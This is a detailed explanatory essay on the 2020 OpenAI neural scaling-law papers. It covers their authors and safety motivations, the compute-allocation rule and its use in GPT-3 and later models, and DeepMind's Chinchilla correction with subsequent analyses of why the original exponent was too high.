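# The 2020 neural scaling-law papers: their effect on AI investment and capability, and whether it could have been foreseen

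## What the 2020 scaling-law papers were and who wrote them

In January and October 2020, researchers at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, published two papers on how the performance of neural networks depends on their size, their training data and the computing power used to train them. They found that performance improves along smooth curves that a simple equation can describe, so a laboratory can use small training runs to estimate how well a much larger model will perform. Several of the researchers worked on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and some of them have since described the research as part of that effort. But the same equations also help anyone who wants to build a more powerful model. The case raises the question of whether researchers can tell, before they publish, how far work done for safety reasons will make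 AI more powerful.

### The two papers

In the January paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models and compared the results. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and most of these were Transformers, the network design behind OpenAI's GPT models. They ranged in size from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count (N) is the usual measure of its size. The training text came from about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Software split its 16 billion words into about 23 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The number of training tokens (D) measures how much data a model gets.

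Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, so C is roughly 6 × N × D. The totals are so large that researchers often count them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, which is what a machine running at 10^15 operations a second performs in a day. A single pass over all 23 billion tokens with the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 petaflop/s-days.

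Performance here means loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Loss is calculated from the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. On the paper's scale, a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 20.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with model size as a power law, meaning that whenever N grows by a fixed factor, the loss shrinks by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, as long as data and compute do not run short. A model with a loss of 3.0 would reach 2.85 after one doubling and about 2.71 after two, and the probability it typically gives to the right token would rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 17 and then 1 in 15. These gains are small, and halving the loss would take about thirteen doublings, or a model some 9,000 times larger. The result was interesting because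 the trend was so regular. It held across six orders of magnitude in model size and showed no sign of bending at the upper end. A scaling law is a fitted equation like this one that predicts loss from N, D or C. Kaplan and colleagues also used such equations to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data.

Nine months later, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether the pattern held beyond language. They trained Transformers on images, video, images paired with text, and computer-generated mathematics problems. In every case, loss followed the same kind of curve, with an added constant for the loss that no amount of scale removes. They then adapted some of the image models to classify images, and the error rate also fell smoothly as the models grew. They called this "a striking confirmation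 of the importance of neural scaling laws for AI capabilities".

That last step matters because people buy a model for its abilities, not its loss, and abilities can improve quite unevenly as loss falls. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both papers, gave an example in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). He said that loss declines steadily as language models grow, yet a model with five billion parameters always fails at adding two- or three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion gets them right 70 or 80% of the time. A scaling law for loss therefore gives good reason to expect a better model, but much less reason to expect any particular skill.

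Research done for safety reasons has a capability side effect when it helps make AI systems more powerful or speeds up their development. People who do such research worry about this themselves. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, the AI company that several of the papers' authors went on to found, commits to making every effort to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It also classes any work "that makes large language models more efficient" as capabilities research, which it generally does not publish. Advice on how to get the lowest loss from a fixed budget seems to fit that description. Yet a year earlier Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had told the Future of Life Institute that scaling-law research was part of the company's safety work, because it helps predict what properties will appear at what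 size. Both classifications are reasonable, since forecasting what a larger model will do also helps a developer decide whether to build it.

### The authors

Ten people signed the January paper and nineteen the October one. Seven names appear on both, which makes twenty-two authors in all. These eight matter most for the question of motive:

| Author | January 2020 paper | October 2020 paper | Later affiliation |
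|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Co-led the research | Co-led the research and wrote the paper | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Co-led the research | Co-led the research | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Gave guidance throughout | Argued for a broad study | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Worked on the Transformer code | Worked on the training code | Co-founder of Anthropic |
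| Tom Henighan | Ran experiments on an older network design | Ran the image and video experiments | Anthropic, from January 2021 |
| Benjamin Mann | Not an author | Worked on the training code | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Not an author | Worked on video modelling | OpenAI until 2024, then Anthropic |
| Alec Radford | Worked on the Transformer code and the text datasets | Worked on image encoding and datasets | OpenAI until December 2024, then independent research |

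The January paper's other authors were Benjamin Chess, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Jeffrey Wu. Gray also co-wrote the October paper, as did Mor Katz, Mark Chen, Christopher Hesse, Jacob Jackson, Heewoo Jun, Prafulla Dhariwal, Chris Hallacy, Aditya Ramesh, Nick Ryder and Daniel Ziegler.

Here, a safety-motivated researcher is someone who says that reducing the risks of advanced AI was a main reason for their work, regardless of the work's effect. The evidence is strongest for the people who left for Anthropic at its start. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that all seven who moved from OpenAI to start the company "think and care a lot about AI safety". In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among the company's co-founders, one of them says the scaling research was done within the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. Henighan's professional profile on The Org fits this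 account, listing him on OpenAI's safety team from July 2019 until he left.

Sources describe Amodei's own job at OpenAI in different ways. When he resigned, OpenAI (2020) called him its vice president of research and credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made the laboratory well known. Five months later, Waters and Kruppa (2021) called him OpenAI's former head of AI safety in the *Financial Times* article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*. The two descriptions are compatible, and his account connects them. He told Fortune (2023) that his group inside OpenAI had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving, almost without end, as more compute went into them, and that scale alone would not give models the right values.

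Accounts of the papers do not usually describe Radford in this way. He was the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018, and he stayed at the company for nearly four years after the Anthropic group left. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Alec Radford*, he later advised Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. Schulman falls somewhere in between. Data Center Dynamics reported that when he left OpenAI in 2024, he said he wanted to deepen his focus on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This is weak evidence of why he helped with video models in 2020. There is less evidence about the remaining authors' motives, but that does not show that safety was not among them.

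The papers are therefore accurately described as "partly produced by safety-motivated researchers." Five of the January paper's ten authors went to Anthropic at or near its founding, as did six of the October paper's nineteen. This group had more influence than its size would imply, because Kaplan and McCandlish led both projects and Amodei guided or promoted them. But the experiments also depended on OpenAI's funding and on Transformer code, datasets and computing clusters that many other people there built and ran. The papers were not the work of the safety community alone, though calling them ordinary capabilities research would ignore who was in charge.

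Anthropic's account of this history favours its own founders. Its *Core views* document credits several members of its future founding team with developing scaling laws in 2019, and Kaplan repeated the claim almost word for word in a written statement to the US Senate. The claim is true of the people who led the work. But the founders of a company known for safety gave this account afterwards, and the papers contain only slight evidence of a concern with safety. The word "safety" appears in neither abstract. The October paper's acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, but they also thank Ilya Sutskever, who set OpenAI's research direction jointly with Amodei.

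### Timeline, 2017 to 2022

- December 2017: Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu publish *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*.
- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and withholds the full model for fear of misuse.
- 22 July 2019: OpenAI (2019) announces a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish the first scaling-law paper.
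- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.
- October 2020: Henighan and colleagues publish the second scaling-law paper.
- 29 December 2020: OpenAI announces that Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues are leaving.
- Early 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- 28 May 2021: Anthropic (2021) announces $124 million in funding and lists scaling laws among its team's earlier research.
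- March 2022: DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presents Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT to the public.

### Four separate questions

Whether the papers helped cause the AI boom through this sequence of events depends on four questions that people often conflate when arguing about the case.

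After January 2020, laboratories changed how they chose the size of their models, how much data they used and how much they spent, and these changes are largely documented.

How much of the change the papers caused is much harder to settle. The answer depends on what would have happened if the work had not been done, or if it had been done but not published. These cases differ because the team had its results in 2019 and, by Anthropic's account, they helped to justify training GPT-3. Keeping the papers private would therefore have withheld the findings from other laboratories but not from OpenAI. When the first paper appeared, the Baidu study had already been public for two years, and Microsoft had made its investment six months earlier.

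The reasons for doing and publishing the research matter when judging the authors, but good reasons would not make the capability side effect any smaller. A large side effect also would not show that the authors were insincere.

What the authors could have foreseen depends only on what a careful person could have known in January 2020. OpenAI had not yet introduced GPT-3, and ChatGPT was almost three years away. Their later success is not evidence that anyone should have predicted it, but the authors did have the scaling curves, which most outsiders lacked.

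## What the papers measured and the advice they gave on spending compute

Kaplan and colleagues based their curves on many training runs that differed in only a few respects. They varied the size of the model and the amount of training text, from 22 million tokens to all 23 billion of WebText2, their name for the Reddit-linked pages. They also tried different network shapes and batch sizes, a batch being the group of tokens a model processes between updates of its parameters. A standard run made 250,000 updates on batches of about 524,000 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in all, which is nearly six passes over the collection. The team measured loss on 660 million tokens held back from training, so a model could not do well just by memorising its training text.

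Their parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent each token and its position. When they counted the embeddings, loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size, but without them, models of very different depths fell on a single line.

### Three power laws

Three equations summarise the results, one for each thing that can hold a model back:

| What is in short supply | Fitted equation for loss | Effect of doubling it | Effect of multiplying it by ten |
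|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Loss × 0.95 | Loss × 0.84 |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | Loss × 0.94 | Loss × 0.80 |
| Compute (C), in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | Loss × 0.97 | Loss × 0.89 |

Each equation applies under different conditions. The parameter equation describes models trained on plenty of text almost to convergence, the point where more training stops lowering the loss. The token equation describes a large model trained on limited text, with training halted once the loss on held-back text stops falling. The compute equation assumes that the developer has picked the best model size for the available compute and uses small batches, which waste the least compute.

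The exponents carry the information. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

The compute equation matters most to anyone with a budget, and it has the smallest exponent. Each doubling of compute lowers the loss by the same small proportion, about 3.4%. A 10% reduction takes roughly eight times the compute, a further 10% takes eight times as much again, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues say plainly that returns diminish.

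Adding only parameters or only data also eventually brings little improvement. A large model with too little text starts to overfit, learning quirks of its training text that don't help with new text. A model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid this.

Several further results made larger models look like the best use of compute. When the team held the number of parameters fixed and changed the network's shape, the loss barely changed. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers, the layout of the largest GPT-2. A better layout could therefore lower the loss by a few per cent, while ten times as many parameters could lower it by about 16%. The kind of network still mattered. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched Transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind later on.

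Loss also fell on text unlike WebText2, which consists of web pages popular with Reddit users. The gap between loss on WebText2 and loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web stayed roughly constant as models improved. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss, with a very large model needing almost 100 times fewer than the smallest.

### How to divide a compute budget

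The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares the choice between model size and training data to taking a picture through a telescope. A wider aperture or a longer exposure gathers more light. Model size corresponds to the aperture and the amount of training to the exposure, and a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other.

Kaplan and colleagues worked out the trade from a fourth equation, which describes how loss falls during training. It adds two terms:

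Loss = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if it trained forever. The second is the additional loss that further training could remove. Compute depends on both N and S, because C is about 6 × N × B × S, where B is the number of tokens in a batch.

Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and, to keep compute fixed, trains it for 1% fewer updates. The first term shrinks by about 0.077% and the second grows by about 0.76%. At the best split these changes cancel, which happens when the second term is about a tenth of the first. This leads to the advice to stop training early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

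That ratio stays the same at every budget, so both terms have to shrink together as the budget grows. To lower the loss by 1%, N must grow by about 13% and S by about 1.3%. The most useful batch size also rises as loss falls, by nearly 5% in this case. Compute therefore grows by about 19%, and roughly two-thirds of that growth goes into parameters. The published exponents give N growing as C^0.68 by this route. The paper reports 0.71 for its own version of the calculation and 0.73 when the authors read the best model size directly off their training runs. They adopted 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for data:

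N grows as C^0.73, and D grows as C^0.27.

With ten times the compute, model size (N) rises by a factor of 10^0.73, or about 5.4, and the amount of training data (D) by 10^0.27, or about 1.9. The two factors multiply to ten because compute is proportional to N times D.

Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that parameters get most of the extra compute because loss responds to them so slowly. If a developer neglected the slower-improving resource, its share of the loss would soon outweigh everything else.

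The fitted constants turn the rule into actual sizes:

| Minimum compute (petaflop/s-days) | Best number of parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 0.6 |

The minimum compute assumes very small batches, and a run with practical batch sizes needs about twice as much. Only the first row falls within the range of model sizes the team trained. The other rows are extrapolations, and by the last one the model has more parameters than training tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later recommended using a much larger share of added compute for training data and less for model size.

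Before 2020, researchers typically trained a model until it had nearly stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues compared their rule with a run that stops 2% above the loss it would eventually reach, which they took as typical. Their rule reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. More updates would still help, but as *the scaling inconsistency*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains, a developer with enough compute for them would do better to use it on a larger model.

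The rule also meant that, with more chips, developers could train a better model without a much longer wait, provided that engineers could split the work among the chips. Many machines can share the work of a larger model or a larger batch, but updates have to happen one after another. With a billion times more compute, the fitted exponents call for a model nearly four million times larger and batches about 145 times larger, but less than twice as many updates.

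A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, and a smaller model takes less compute to run once it is in use. An error in the rule's exponent is more serious, because the resulting error in model size compounds with every tenfold increase in the compute budget.

### The limits the authors stated

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their equations contradict each other at large scale. Their compute equation predicts the loss a developer will reach by following their rule for spending compute. Their data equation gives the lowest loss any model can reach on a given amount of text. The rule adds text so slowly as compute grows that the predicted loss eventually falls below this minimum.

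The published constants show where the two trends conflict. At 1 petaflop/s-day the predicted loss is 2.66, which is above 2.12, the lowest loss that 20 billion tokens allow, so there is no conflict. At 10,000 petaflop/s-days the prediction and the minimum are almost equal, at 1.68 and 1.67. At 100,000 the prediction is 1.49, which is impossible if the minimum is 1.58. At least one trend therefore had to break by the point where they cross. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" placed that crossing near 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, and warned that each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper's guess was that the crossing might mark the point where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text.

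Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in image models and proposed an explanation. Larger models learn more from each training example, so while models are small, enlarging them is the most efficient way to improve performance. Once a model learns nearly everything it can from the data in a single pass, only more data will help. If that is right, developers should at some point put less of their extra compute into model size and more into data. Henighan and colleagues accepted that the best ratio "may eventually change".

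So a careful reader in late 2020 could see that the rule was temporary, but when it would expire was much less clear, because a 5% change in one exponent moves the crossing a long way. *the scaling inconsistency* argued that GPT-3 was already close to the crossing and that text alone would not take models much further. It underestimated the supply of text, putting the whole of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, at 410 billion tokens, less than a third of what Chinchilla would use.

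The January paper also acknowledges that it has no theory of why the power laws hold, which makes it hard to know when to rely on them. Its fits were poor for very small datasets, and it says the researchers may have tuned some training settings badly. The budget rule recommends stopping runs before convergence. The paper notes that such short runs may benefit from a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters, but that the researchers had not tried this.

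The last limit is that smooth progress in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", as the researchers wrote, just as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. For the October paper, researchers asked each model in the GPT-3 family who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave no real weight to the right names. Somewhat larger ones recognised that the answer was a president but favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the larger models in the family got both right. Yet the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly as the models grew.

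According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3's text was qualitatively different from GPT-2's as well as better on a technical measure, and it showed signs of concepts that the smaller model had missed. An average can also hide uneven progress. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with between 10^18 and 10^20 operations and found that extra compute affected fields of knowledge, varieties of English and risky behaviours to different degrees.

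### Images, video and mathematics

The January paper did not establish which of its findings applied only to language. To find out, Henighan and colleagues trained models on about 100 million web images, shrunk to between 8 × 8 and 32 × 32 pixels; about 100 hours of video in 700,000 clips; captioned pictures; and computer-generated problems in algebra, calculus, probability and other branches of mathematics. The largest models had about three billion parameters.

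One equation fitted all of it:

Loss = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x stands for model size or compute, and x₀ and α are fitted constants that depend on the type of data. The new term is L∞, the irreducible loss. Even a perfect model could not fully predict what comes next, because any data is partly random, and the authors interpreted L∞ as an estimate of that randomness. The rest of the loss measures how far the model is from a perfect one, and this part followed a power law.

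Very small images allowed a test close to the irreducible loss, which was about 602 nats per image for 8 × 8 pictures (both papers measure loss in nats). By the fit, a model with a billion parameters came within about 4 nats of that, so it had learned nearly everything there was to learn about such pictures. The fit implied that coming within 1 nat of the irreducible loss would take about 1,900 petaflop/s-days for 8 × 8 images, 1.7 × 10^10 for 16 × 16 and 2.7 × 10^26 for 32 × 32. The authors did not think practical work would need a perfect model, but the last figure shows that a smooth trend can extend to amounts of compute nobody could obtain.

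Even with results from GPT-3, the researchers could not estimate the floor for language, meaning the loss that would remain however much compute was used. This leaves a gap in any long-range forecast. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the pure power law of January 2020 with DeepMind's later equation, which includes a large constant. The two equations give similar predictions over a certain range of compute but very different ones far beyond it, so a good fit to existing models doesn't show which is right in the long run.

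Models could keep improving in useful ways after their loss reached the floor. In the 32 × 32 image models with more than roughly ten million parameters, the loss on predicting images had begun to level off, but the classifiers that the team made from them kept improving along a straight power law. Models trained only to classify, without first learning to predict images, overfitted as they grew. The team inferred that the last small reductions in loss can hold a good deal of meaning, which gives developers a reason to keep scaling even when the loss curve flattens.

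The mathematics results were less encouraging. The models were trained on problems up to difficulty level 10 and then tested on problems up to level 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had reached a lower loss in training. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well, so size by itself did not help them solve problems harder than those they were trained on.

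The researchers had expected the best use of compute to depend on the kind of data, and were most surprised by how similar it was. The exponent for model size ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 across all the kinds of data, close to the 0.73 for language. Ten times the compute called for roughly five times the parameters and twice the data, whether the model was learning sentences or video. The researchers acknowledged that this ran somewhat against conventional wisdom, and that they had not yet trained models in the range where the rule calls for far fewer tokens than parameters. The best network shape varied more. For images and mathematics, the best ratio of width to depth was at least ten times smaller than for language, so the January result on shape did not mean that one layout suits every kind of data.

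The January results left open the possibility that steady returns to scale were peculiar to text. The October extension gave companies working on images or video grounds to expect similar returns, and they could plan for them using almost the same rule. Henighan and colleagues also suggested that many abilities may lie on a spectrum and become available continuously as scale increases. At the time this was a conjecture, supported mainly by GPT-3 and the image classifiers.

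The blog post *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli* (2020), written a month after the paper, suggested that such curves may be inevitable when researchers measure performance with this type of loss. If so, finding the same shape in every kind of data is less remarkable than it looks. But developers would still have to run experiments to find the exponents, which they need for planning.

### A description, a forecast and a recipe

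The work produced a description, a forecast and a recipe, which can affect AI development in different ways. The description is that loss fell smoothly as model size, training data and compute increased in the models studied. The forecast is that loss will keep falling in models that nobody has trained yet. The recipe is a rule for splitting a compute budget between parameters and data.

The description has the strongest support but, taken alone, the least practical use. Zhao cautions that a scaling law is a pattern within one experimental set-up, and that changing the data, network or training method can alter it. He also calls these laws planning tools, since a developer can fit one to cheap runs and use it to forecast the result of an expensive run before paying for it.

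The forecast can persuade a company to buy more compute even if the company ignores the advice on how to use it. It is less certain than the description of the measured results because it assumes that the same trend continues outside the measured range. The January paper, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", estimated that its equations would fail near 10,000 petaflop/s-days. A standard training run with its largest model takes about 14, so compute could grow several hundredfold before reaching that point, which was enough to make the forecast valuable in 2020.

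The recipe helps people who have already decided to spend. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that following it also achieves the same loss with about a third of the compute. The recipe can be wrong even if the other two are right. A 2017 Baidu study had found that data should grow faster than model size, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that they had found the reverse.

Zhao gets a much more even split between parameters and data from the papers' own numbers. He derives the best split for a simplified case in which loss depends only on parameters and tokens. With the January exponents of 0.076 and 0.095, his formula has parameters growing as C^0.56 and data as C^0.44, where C is compute. The difference shows how heavily the papers' advice depended on the choice of equation. Zhao's derivation isn't better, though, because the January data curve came from models that read the same text several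 times.

Publishing the description of how loss falls with scale also meant publishing the forecast, because anyone can extend a straight line on a graph. The recipe for spending compute was easier to withhold, because it also required the equation for loss during training, the relation between loss and batch size, and the table of fitted constants. A paper could have omitted these and still reported that loss falls smoothly with scale.

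## How the advice changed the way large models were trained

OpenAI already had the rule from the January paper when it planned GPT-3. The model has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, cites the scaling-law analysis as the basis for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. The analysis also found that a network's shape barely affects the loss, so OpenAI could choose dimensions that divided conveniently among its chips.

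The number of training tokens per parameter fell sharply between RoBERTa-Large, which Facebook released in 2019, and GPT-3. RoBERTa-Large has 355 million parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 5,600 per parameter. OpenAI used a similar amount of compute to train a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, or about 110 per parameter. The full GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. A shortage of text doesn't explain the drop, because OpenAI had collected roughly 500 billion tokens and its training run covered less than half of the largest part, a filtered copy of Common Crawl.

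Other laboratories then built models along the same lines, until DeepMind broke the pattern with Chinchilla:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (2021) | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
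| Chinchilla (2022) | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, describe the January rule as influential in setting the size of GPT-3 and several later models. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, because the first four models differ threefold in size but were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, whereas the rule calls for more data as the budget grows. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens for all eight sizes of GPT-3, even the smallest, with 125 million parameters, and DeepMind did the same for all six models in the Gopher family. Laboratories seem to have adopted the general lesson that extra compute should go into parameters, but copied GPT-3's token count instead of recalculating the best split for each budget.

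### What each rule recommends for GPT-3's budget

GPT-3's training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 operations. That is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The January paper's constants use minimum compute, which is half of that, or about 1,820:

Parameters = 1.3 × 10^9 × 1,820^0.73 ≈ 310 billion

Tokens = 2 × 10^10 × 1,820^0.27 ≈ 150 billion

Multiplying back gives 6 × 310 billion × 150 billion = 2.8 × 10^23, about a tenth short of the budget, because the published constants are rounded. A model with 310 billion parameters that used the whole budget would get about 170 billion tokens. (In their main text, Kaplan and colleagues print a data constant of 4 × 10^10, twice the one in their appendix. It would give about 280 billion tokens, close to GPT-3's actual number, but a 310-billion-parameter model would then cost 5.2 × 10^23 operations. The appendix has the consistent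 figure.)

Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is easier to apply. If N is the number of parameters and D, the number of training tokens, is 20 × N, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120 × N². For a compute budget of 3.15 × 10^23 operations, N is the square root of 3.15 × 10^23 / 120, or about 51 billion, and D is about 1 trillion.

| Choice for 3.15 × 10^23 operations | Parameters | Training tokens |
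|---|---|---|
| January 2020 rule | 310 billion | 150–170 billion |
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla's rule | 51 billion | 1 trillion |

OpenAI therefore did not follow its own researchers' rule exactly. GPT-3 was a little over half the recommended size. By the January equations, this required only about 20% more training compute and made the model much cheaper to run. Of the four early models, Megatron-Turing NLG came closest to the rule, which would have given it about 650 billion parameters. By Chinchilla's rule, GPT-3 was more than three times too large.

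### The Chinchilla experiment

DeepMind's researchers returned to the question after training Gopher. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. In the first, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each one. Loss plotted against size then made a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size for that budget. For the third, they fitted one equation to all the runs:

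Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the loss due to having too few parameters and too few tokens.

The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the January paper. With ten times the compute, a developer following the new rule would make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger. Under the old rule, the model would grow 5.4 times and the dataset 1.9 times.

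DeepMind then tested the prediction on a full-sized model. The three estimates of the best size for roughly the compute that Gopher had used ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, on nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. It also outperformed Gopher on all but four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, and did better than GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests.

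The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. DeepMind had also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, and adjusted the mix of training text and how it was split into tokens. It had only two runs to compare at this scale. But the size and consistency of the improvement, from a model that also cost a quarter as much to run, persuaded most of the field. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) credits the study with starting a trend towards smaller models trained on more data.

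### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that the old rule gave worse models, but they had not established what went wrong in the experiments behind it. According to *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, Hoffmann's team pointed to several differences in set-up, including larger models, later measurements and a different learning-rate schedule.

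The learning-rate schedule drew the most attention. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. The final lowering reduces the loss. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard run, the rate reached zero only at the end of the 131 billion tokens. When they measured the loss partway through, the rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this had made short runs look worse than they were and so distorted the rule.

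In 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising language models at OpenAI, made a related argument in a blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, and called the problem a bug. The post became widely known in China through a lurid Wallstreetcn article about OpenAI's supposed downfall, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. In that account, the error has three parts. Every model had the same allowance of about 130 billion tokens, which left the large ones short of data. The falling learning rate then flattened the loss curves, making more data look useless. Finally, Kaplan and colleagues reassured readers that results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule".

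The first part does not fit the numbers, because the largest model in the January study had 1.5 billion parameters and a full run gave it about 87 tokens per parameter, over four times what Chinchilla's rule recommends. The second part also fails, because the best stopping points came long before the learning rate had fallen much. In Porian and colleagues' version of the experiment, training on more than 10 billion tokens was not optimal at any budget they tested, and by that point the rate had dropped by less than 1.5%. The third part is stronger. Kaplan and colleagues' remark was about results at convergence, but under their budget rule developers stop well before convergence, so the remark gave no assurance about the runs that mattered.

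Porian and colleagues went further and reproduced the faulty result before repairing it. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, more than 900 runs in all, on two collections of web text. They began with settings close to those of the January paper and corrected them one after another, estimating the exponent for model size at each stage:

| Experiment | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
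|---|---|---|
| Settings close to the January paper | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the cost of the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is higher than the familiar 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues also started higher, at 0.88, and then adjusted their results for batch size to get 0.73.

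The January paper's compute count left out the output layer, which turns a model's internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This omission lowered the total by about 10% for a large model but about 90% for the smallest ones, so small models appeared to use far less compute than they did.

The warm-up was fixed at 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which could be longer than a small model's entire ideal training run. Such a model had to keep training just to finish the warm-up, so the best small runs appeared to need a lot of data. Larger runs didn't have this problem, so the data needed seemed to grow very slowly with compute. The large fixed batches had a similar effect, because they left the best small runs with only a few hundred updates.

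Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation suggested matching the decay to each run, but doing so moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The settings in the last row give Chinchilla's value without any decay. With those settings, the best ratio on RefinedWeb stayed between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter across the budgets tested, whereas with the original settings it ranged from 8 to more than 1,500.

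Pearce and Song trace most of the disagreement to a single choice, the exclusion of embeddings from the parameter count. They fitted a formula for the total number of parameters in a typical model:

Total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

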